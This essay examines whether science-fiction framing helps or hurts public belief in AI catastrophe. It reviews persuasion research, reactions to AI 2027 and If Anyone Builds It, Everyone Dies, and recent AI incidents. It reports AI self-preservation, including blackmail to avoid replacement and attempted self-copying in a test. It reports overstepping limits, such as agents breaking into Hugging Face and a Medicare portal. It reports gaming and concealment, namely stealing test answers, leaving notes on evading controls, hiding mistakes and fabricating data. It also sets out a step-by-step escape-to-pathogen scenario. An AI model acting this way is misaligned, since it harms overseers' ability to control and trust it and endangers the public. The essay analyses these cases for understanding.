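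The choice of audience also depends on what a speaker wants. The opinion of researchers at AI companies matters most if they can solve the problem with the money they already have, but voters also have to care if the solution needs large public spending. Skluug was thinking of the second case, and thought one moment of real alarm might be worth more than getting ten listeners to find the argument reasonable.

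As a precedent, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of asteroid research. Ord recalled that a comet hit Jupiter, and that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew wide attention at about the time the research won lasting bipartisan support in the US. People saw the real comet impact on the news, so it is hard to know how much the films added. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

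Yglesias instead starts from a BBC article in which AI researchers complained that *The Terminator* creates misplaced fears. He reasons that if the films annoy complacent researchers, worried ones should use them. This assumes that the researchers in the article are right about how the films affect the public, and that fear of Skynet leads people to learn more. He admits that he isn't sure how much public awareness matters.

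In his sample conversation, a stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the work is about something like the Terminator. The researcher answers "Basically!" and then explains that the worry is Skynet's decision, not androids with shotguns. A researcher who began with "not really" could give the same explanation, so the practical difference between the two answers can be small, and it matters mainly if the stranger remembers only those opening words.

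### Whether denial backfires

Saying "this isn't *The Terminator*" also reminds people of *The Terminator*. *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016) reviews evidence that such corrections can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, people read health claims labelled true or false. Immediately afterwards, they could tell which were which. Three days later, they were more likely to think that any claim they had seen was true, and they accepted a false claim more often if they had been told three times that it was false than if they had been told once.

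In another study, undergraduates read a flyer that set out myths and facts about flu. Within half an hour they remembered some of the myths as facts. They were also less willing to get vaccinated than people who had read only the facts or nothing at all. Schwarz and colleagues explain such results by arguing that familiar statements are easy to process, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. A claim can still feel familiar after people forget that it was labelled false. By the same reasoning, someone who hears an expert reject the Terminator comparison might later recall only that the expert mentioned AI and the Terminator together.

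Later research has weakened this finding. In 2017 Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky reported that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim than when they avoided it. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky and 21 other researchers, concludes that backfire effects are uncommon and that fear of them shouldn't stop people from correcting a myth. The handbook advises more caution with myths that few people have heard, but that exception hardly applies to a film as famous as *The Terminator*.

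The experiments also differ from the AI case because a flu myth is false, while AI risk does partly resemble a film. None of them tested whether denying the resemblance makes listeners take the warning less seriously, which is what worries AI researchers. So there is little reason to think that denial does much harm, but also no evidence that it helps.

People who learn that part of a story was wrong often keep relying on it, so Schwarz and colleagues recommend in their review giving them an accurate account to replace it. This advice doesn't depend on backfire effects. Saying "It's not like *The Terminator*" doesn't describe the danger. The Conversation article at least offers a replacement, extreme intelligence, though it is harder to picture than a robot.

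The review also describes an experiment that complicates the complaint about pictures. People were more likely to believe that the musician Nick Cave was alive when they saw his photograph beside that claim, and others were more likely to believe that he was dead when they saw the same photograph beside the opposite claim. A picture of the Terminator might similarly make it easier to imagine AI killing people, and so to believe that it could. But a film still may also suggest that the claim beside it is fiction, which a photograph of a real musician doesn't.

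### Amodei's advice on tone

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to a style more than to any one film. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the benefits of AI, he wrote that people who discuss radical futures often use an excessively "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, and that this makes others take them less seriously. He didn't deny that such technologies were possible, but he thought the tone brought in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and put off people outside a small subculture.

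His essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), applies the same criticism to warnings. He complains that some of the least sensible people became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He expected a backlash. Yet he takes the essay's title from a scene in the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence, so he evidently doesn't object to borrowing a question from science fiction. His remarks on tone are the impressions of someone who often speaks to politicians and investors, and he gives no data to support them. He also sells AI, which gives him a commercial reason to prefer calm language.

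### Two catastrophe stories from 2025

Two well-known works of 2025 told the catastrophe as a story, which Amodei's advice would seem to discourage. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an invented company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, which intensifies the race. A later model, Agent-4, secretly works against the company, and researchers find signs of this but no proof. The story then splits. In one ending OpenBrain races on and humanity loses, and in the other it slows down and humans stay in control.

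In the second story, the middle part of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fictional company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures.

The writers of both stories use several devices to keep readers from treating them as mere entertainment:

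| Device | *AI 2027* | The story of Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Month by month for most of 2027 | The near future |
| Forecasts | Figures for computing power, research speed, revenue and public opinion | The plot is an illustration, not a prediction |
| Notes | Footnotes, explanatory boxes and separate research forecasts | Chapter-by-chapter notes online |
| Endings | Two | One |
| Disclaimers | It depicts one of many possible futures and recommends neither ending | A superintelligence would have many other ways to win |

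*AI 2027* also presents its authors' methods and record as reasons to trust it. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, which names many of the reviewers, hundreds of people reviewed the text. The group offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. In *AI 2027*'s introduction, Kokotajlo admits that "much of this is guesswork", then points to his team's research and his own successful forecast from 2021.

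These devices support the early chapters of AI 2027 much better than the catastrophe. AI 2027 says that its forecasts up to 2026 rely heavily on extending existing trends, and that what follows is far less certain. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything, but the accompanying estimate was that this might take up to five times more or less time, or anywhere from ten weeks to five years. AI 2027 describes April 2027 as the last point that feels anything like a robust prediction, and the machines' victory comes after that. A reader impressed by the footnotes could easily have more confidence in the ending than its own writers do.

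*AI 2027* also answers the science-fiction objection in its plot. In May 2027 most officials and academics still underestimate AI, partly "because it sounds like science fiction". By October the White House is nervous because things that sound like science fiction keep happening. A sceptical reader can recognise the objection and see the characters regret it. But a story's writer decides who turns out to be right, so the officials' mistake isn't evidence that real sceptics are mistaken.

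### The reception of AI 2027

The AI critic Gary Marcus saw part of a draft, and the group lists him among its reviewers. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he called the result "a work of fiction, not a work of science", compared it to Michael Crichton's thrillers and said that Netflix should buy it. He also complained that where readers need to know how a new model works, the story switches to the president hearing about it in a briefing, so they learn that it exists but not how it was built.

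Marcus also disputed particular steps in the plot. It needs AI that is great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, which he thought very unlikely. It also relies on synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems generate. He accepted that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but not that it works for questions such as how a 30 percent tariff would affect the world economy.

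Marcus was less fair about "neuralese", which he called science-fiction mumbo jumbo. *AI 2027* explains the idea in some detail. Current models keep track of long reasoning by writing it out in words, and each word or fragment carries only about 17 bits of information. A model that passed its internal state back to itself, as thousands of numbers, could retain far more, but people could no longer read its reasoning. *AI 2027* cites a 2024 paper from Meta that tried this. It also says that, to its authors' knowledge, no leading company had adopted the method in its best models, so Marcus had good reason to doubt the scenario's date for it.

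Marcus tried to show how improbable the whole story is by supposing that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, which gives a total probability of about 4 in 100 billion. That result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent figure. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the total is 0.4 percent, and at 80 percent it is 17 percent. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI that speeds up research makes the next invention more likely. And a late step may only delay the catastrophe. The calculation is a good argument against expecting this exact story on schedule, but it doesn't show that the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole is "indistinguishable from zero".

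Other readers used the language of fiction without meaning it as a dismissal. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* says that people can read the work as a forecast or as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI laboratories' culture, and recommends reading it both ways. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes part of the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters against engineered diseases. He then takes the scenario's assumptions further, to "full science fiction", and asks readers to consider a defence made of microscopic air filters inside the body.

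The critics in AI Futures Project's own round-up of responses mostly argued about steps too. Max Harms doubted that one American company would lead so clearly. Azeem Azhar thought tariffs could delay progress by making data centres more expensive. Steve Newman appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule about how far a process can speed up when part of it can't. If a share *b* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

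1 ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*).

If 1 percent of the work stays slow, the total speed-up can't exceed 100 times, however fast the rest becomes. Newman calculated that the scenario needs a speed-up of about 250 times, so the slow part would have to be under 0.4 percent. In a reply that the scenario's team endorsed, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that once AI is better than the best humans at every research task, no task has to stay at human speed, and that the serious limit is the computing power available for experiments.

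The people being criticized chose what to include in the round-up and may have left out simple ridicule. It still shows that a scenario with dates and numbers can draw detailed objections. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, so if the scenario carried a stigma, it didn't keep readers away.

The US vice president, JD Vance, has apparently read *AI 2027*. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which he said so to the columnist Ross Douthat, who then asked about the government's ability to respond in a scenario that was "not like the ultimate Skynet scenario". Douthat may have wanted to discuss something more likely, or to spare Vance an embarrassing subject, but he used a film reference to set aside the most extreme outcome, which is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. The response also argues that many people took *AI 2027* as a warning about competition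 with China instead of unsafe AI. Marcus had a similar worry, that such stories help AI companies raise money and encourage the US and China to race.

### What the authors have forecast since

Many readers of AI 2027 took the year in its title as the date by which its writers expected AI to surpass humans. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because many things could cause a delay. They gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. Each is unlikely, so none appears in the story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). A scenario that includes only likely events therefore tends to run faster than its writers expect.

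They have revised their forecasts in both directions. In July 2025 they made their median date for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75 percent. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

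The largest change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of this before 2029. They rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the story. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made mistakes.

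Marcus predicted that the scenario would prove too early "by years if not decades". His prediction now looks doubtful for the research speed-up, one of the parts he found most like fiction. The new forecasts are much weaker evidence about the ending, because a company could automate its research without losing control of the result.

### The reception of the book's story

In *The end is nigh*, written for The Spectator, the journalist James Ball (2025) called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", weak technical analysis and worse geopolitics. (He is not Philip Ball, the science writer who calls AI apocalypse a fantasy.) Much of his complaint is about quality. He compared the parables that open the chapters to a school play about road safety, and noticed that sceptics in them tend to scoff at a wiser, alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. He also argued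 that the book doesn't explain how today's AI would lead to one that could kill everyone, or why safeguards would have to fail.

The reviewer for The Argument used a similar label, "sci-fi parable", but unlike the previous reviewer did not think the story failed. This reviewer had never doubted that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and compared people's plans to contain one with a five-year-old's attempts to deceive a parent while covered in superglue. The review recommends the book to anyone who does doubt it, but complains that the book barely defends two other assumptions: that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions well without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense.

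*I enjoyed most of IABIED* praised the prose and parables of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but disagreed with the claim in the book's title. In New Zealand, The Listener remarked that the warning wasn't original, since science fiction had been giving it for more than a century. Some prominent bloggers had recommended the book to the public despite doubting its main claim. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier answered that "details matter" and disputed the idea that anything that draws attention to AI risk must be good.

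In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it ends up with something like a different language, and an alarm that should go off doesn't. A video version changed these details to keep the plot simple and closer to current AI systems, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

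Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects mainly to one step in the argument, the claim that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later republished it with a new introduction describing an Anthropic experiment that counted against this objection. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time. When the researchers said that good grades would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3 percent. The models may have learned from training to avoid causing harm, which is very different from wanting power. Still, the reviewer had challenged a claim that an experiment could test, and reported the evidence against the objection.

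## Whether grounding a scenario in present AI makes it more believable

James Ball complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't explain how today's AI would lead to a system that could kill everyone. Writers can try to answer this complaint by grounding a scenario in existing AI systems, incidents or test results. The three main ways to do this each suit a different kind of sceptic.

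- Starting from existing systems: the story opens with an AI agent of the kind that offices already use. This is for readers who doubt that machines can do such things.
- Citing real incidents or tests: the story includes something an AI system has actually done. This is for readers who object that nothing like it has ever happened.
- Tying events to the reader's own life: the story takes place at the reader's bank or workplace. This is for readers who think the danger has nothing to do with them.

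There is little evidence on whether starting from existing AI systems makes a scenario more believable. After using ChatGPT, some of the Budapest students found the films less far-fetched, but others found them more exaggerated. Researchers have done more work on real incidents and personal stories. However, a story set in the reader's own life can still be full of invented technology, so it may feel closer without being more realistic.

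### Present harms and extinction as rival topics

People who recommend grounding can cite research in which present harms worry the public more than extinction does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans, participants thought existential risks were less likely than present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that AI was less capable of causing them.

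Participants also rated the two kinds of risk as about equal in impact if they happened. This is odd, because human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Participants may have rated both so high that the ten-point scale couldn't show the difference, or they may not have taken the statements about extinction literally.

The headlines about extinction still raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. Hoes announced the paper by writing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries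 About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts the finding but calls that phrase totally inappropriate.

Extinction ranked even lower in a message test the following year. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each participant repeatedly saw four of 18 messages, which covered six topics, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers concluded that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction.

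Both studies compared different topics rather than more and less realistic versions of a single scenario. A preference for hearing about job losses therefore doesn't show that a takeover story would become more believable if it opened in an office. The ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. If 50 percent of people would sign a petition about jobs and 45 percent would sign one about extinction, extinction could rank last despite persuading nearly as many people to sign.

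Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several explanations for the low ranking, but didn't test them: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. If the avoidance of death is the main reason, grounding may not help much, because a more realistic scenario would still involve everyone dying. If the lack of personal experience matters more, a familiar setting could help a lot.

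### Stories with a single victim

In another study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics. Concern about AI rose after both versions, but more after the one about a victim.

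Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and this difference statistically explained the stories' greater effect on concern. But the researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so sympathy for the victim could have made a story seem more vivid and also made readers more worried, even if vividness itself had no effect on concern.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. This is evidence that a story can worry people without being based on a real event. But it was only one story, the death it described was more frightening than most harms from a chatbot, and readers already knew that nerve agents exist. None of the stories was about AI escaping human control.

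Following one person through an AI takeover, as novelists do with wars, may well make the story more vivid. However, the study measured concern, not how likely people thought the events were. A vivid story can raise concern about a danger that doesn't exist, so a worried reader doesn't necessarily understand the risk any better.

### Stories about the reader's own life

The most detailed evidence on personal stories comes from *The As-If Machine*, the study in which people wrote about policy risks with an AI system. Each participant first answered questions about their circumstances. The system used the answers to write an opening, forecast how the event would affect them, and outline a plot. The participant then continued the story for about six minutes while the system suggested phrases.

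The first experiment had 1,007 participants and was about science funding. Some participants used the system to write personal stories about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The second experiment had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the people who wrote personal stories scored, in standard deviations.

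| Measure and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed attitudes about satellites much more than attitudes about science funding. The researchers had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also used different attitude questions in the second experiment, which may explain part of the gap. In the first experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the personal stories were about delayed care, so they differed in more than whose life they described.

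Neither subject was AI catastrophe. The attitude questions about satellites covered the importance of the issue, spending, and willingness to oppose cuts, not the probability of an attack. Someone could feel that a risk concerned them and support spending on it without thinking it any more likely.

An AI takeover story would also be harder to keep personal to the end. Readers can easily imagine their bank freezing their account or their employer's software approving false invoices. But once the machines control the country, little of the reader's ordinary life is left to write about, and this later part of the story is the hardest to believe.

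Familiarity with the subject seems to matter too. In the science-funding experiment, personal stories raised support by 0.32 standard deviations over the expert's story among people who knew little about the issue, but made almost no difference among the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar pattern for AI catastrophe. It compares the answers 89 people gave before and after a Harvard event where Soares gave a short talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed objections to it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

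Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and the speaker helped write the study. In an earlier pilot, *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, but the pilot relied on participants' own reports of the change. Neither study isolated the effect of grounding. They suggest only that people new to the subject can quickly become more worried.

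### A real escape in the script

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Two later reports contained stranger details. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), more than 1,200 agents had coordinated over a message board they had improvised, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were running the attack.

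*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups that tested messages about AI risk. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

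For the second round, in August, the consultancy replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering. This is the most direct evidence that a real incident can make AI catastrophe more believable, much as drone strikes had made autonomous weapons easier to imagine.

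This is still weak evidence, because Engagious gives no sample size or scores and changed several things at once. The new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes might have helped. Removing three technology bosses could also have helped by itself, if conservatives distrusted them.

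Participants in the second round also mentioned more films and television series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks its own references to science fiction may have prompted this. The real incident persuaded people even though they thought of films. Grounding may therefore make a scenario more believable without stopping the comparison to films, because people can use a film to understand an event they already accept as real.

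The groups had supported all six proposed policies in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a campaign for mandatory incident reports, for example, may work even if its audience doesn't believe in an AI takeover.

### Who called the danger real

Several people treated the Hugging Face attack as a rebuttal to the charge that AI catastrophe stories are science fiction. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, said that until recently people had frequently dismissed misaligned AI "as science fiction", and that the attack was a clear warning. J.B. Branch wrote in a newspaper column that it read like a science-fiction movie "except it's completely real". 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem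 since 2016, argues in *'Warning shots' for AI* that events are now bearing out arguments that were once theoretical, though it concedes that the incidents have done no significant damage.

The attack didn't persuade everyone, and some experts cited the same films to play it down. Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) quotes the computer scientist David Parry, who said "This is not Skynet" and compared the agent to a robot vacuum cleaner that spreads dog mess across a kitchen floor. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert, called the affair an economic and geopolitical contest "dressed up as a Terminator story". Another contributor, Dominic Meagher, said it was the closest anyone had come to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

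Parry was right that the attack didn't require a machine with hostile feelings, but most AI catastrophe scenarios don't require one either. Albert Zomaya disliked the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests a mind of its own, but he still called the incident very serious. He pointed out that even a narrow goal can lead an agent to act in ways its designers didn't expect, which is close to Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching robot.

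Other sceptics blamed human error. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed safeguards in their tests, and that the models broke into real systems while trying to complete security tasks. Experts told Axios that the test environments had preventable weaknesses. These conditions are a good reason not to infer that ordinary chatbots are about to escape, but they are less reassuring about catastrophe, because many scenarios also begin with a company's preventable mistake.

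A further group suspected marketing. The computer scientist John Thickstun, quoted in Inquirer's *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*, said that investors hear OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, heard a cruder version from readers who called the attack a publicity stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies that the models hacked a partner of the company and that law enforcement got involved, so any benefit to OpenAI was hardly worth the risk. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses.)

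One of Newton's readers dismissed the attack because the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". On this view, the agent acted like a movie machine because it had learned from texts about them. Newton answers that if stories about dangerous AI can make AI dangerous, people should worry more. People usually cite science fiction as a reason to doubt the danger, but this reader's objection treats it as a possible cause, though nobody in the exchange had shown that it caused this attack.

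Gary Marcus, who had called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, said in an interview for PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that the agents' behaviour was alarming and that the lack of oversight alarmed him most. A critic can therefore take a real incident seriously without accepting a story about where it might lead.

### Contrived tests and disputed incidents

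Laboratory tests are easier to dismiss than an attack on a real company. In a 2025 test, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic said it had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so critics are right to call the test contrived.

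The blackmail test is good evidence that a model could choose blackmail under pressure, but because the situation was contrived, it is poor evidence of how often one would do so in an office. Similarly, engineers who crash a car into a wall learn what the car does in a crash, but not how often drivers crash. A writer can therefore cite the test as a precedent for the behaviour in a scenario, but not for the circumstances.

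Critics can't say that researchers invented a real incident, but they can still dispute what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The agent had been researching healthcare costs, so the incident is harder to dismiss as a hacking test that went too far.

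The Medicare incident was less dramatic than "AI hacks Medicare" suggests. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, though investigators had not yet confirmed this. Both sides said there was no evidence that it had reached any patient records. A writer who describes this as the theft of medical records gives sceptics an easy reason to distrust the rest of the scenario.

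OpenAI has since published other cases. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes six, released on September 16, that came from training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two more that the company classed as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months afterwards. In many scenarios, a company doesn't notice what its own AI is doing. These cases support that part of the story, which readers might otherwise find careless.

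### One scenario, step by step

The following short scenario opens with these events. An AI company gives its agents a hacking test and turns off some of their safeguards. The agents escape and break into another company, and their makers take a week to notice. One agent leaves notes for later versions on how to get around the AI company's controls. A later version follows the notes and copies itself to outside computers. The copies earn money online, rent more computers and stay hidden for a year. They then trick a laboratory into making a pathogen. The pathogen kills most people, and the survivors cannot regain control.

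| Step | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and break into another company | OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 |
| The company takes a week to notice | Fortune reports the same delay |
| An agent leaves notes for later versions on avoiding controls | Unnamed sources told Reuters that this happened, as quoted in Platformer |
| A later version copies itself to outside computers | Claude Opus 4 tried to copy itself in a controlled test, but did not escape |
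| The copies support themselves and hide for a year | None known |
| The copies get a laboratory to make a pathogen | None known |
| The pathogen kills most people and the survivors cannot regain control | None |

An AI has also deceived people during a security test, which is a partial precedent for tricking a laboratory. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, describes a Claude agent that used social engineering, manipulating people to get access or information. But fooling someone in a cyber test is much easier than getting trained biologists to make a weapon without realising it.

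The precedents cover only the early steps of the scenario, well before anyone dies. Even if a reader treats the first three steps as certain and gives each of the other four a one-in-five chance once the previous steps have happened, this particular route to catastrophe has a probability of only 0.16 percent. More evidence about escapes would raise that figure only if it also made one of the later steps more likely.

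An early incident can be evidence that a later step will happen if both have the same cause. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that companies will still be unable to control their agents when those agents are far more capable. If an attack like the one in July was twice as likely if that is true than if it is false, the reader should raise the estimate to about 18 percent. That increase is substantial, but it applies only to the chance that companies can't control the agents, not to the chance that the agents could make a pathogen or survive for a year in hiding.

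The same incident can support a more hopeful conclusion. Hugging Face contained the attack, and the intruder got only "several credentials" and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American. If people usually catch such failures while they are small, the later steps in the scenario become less likely. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the psychologist Michael Noetel replies that people caught this model because it made no effort to hide, and he predicts that smarter models will learn to cover their tracks. The July attack can't settle this disagreement because it involved only the kind of system that people caught.

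A lack of precedent doesn't make a step impossible either. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power or make AI a thousand times larger. Companies then found the money by ordinary means. This example is a fair warning against calling a step magic, but it has the same selection bias as the stories about radio pioneers.

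Some readers reject a scenario at the point where it goes beyond precedent. AI Futures Project grounds the early chapters of *AI 2027* in real trends and research, but in the darker ending an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill the survivors. One blogger quoted that passage and attributed the forecast to "severe mental illness". More footnotes in the opening would not have answered this critic, but it might have helped to explain how an AI could obtain the weapons and why nobody would stop it.

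Readers can make the opposite mistake and let a realistic opening persuade them of the ending. A writer can reduce this danger by saying plainly where the known events stop and the speculation begins. To test whether readers have noticed, the writer could ask them after each step of a draft how likely the next one is, assuming that everything so far has happened. If including a real incident raises only their estimates for the escape, it has made the opening more believable. If it also raises their estimates for the pathogen, they may be finding the ending more likely than the incident justifies.
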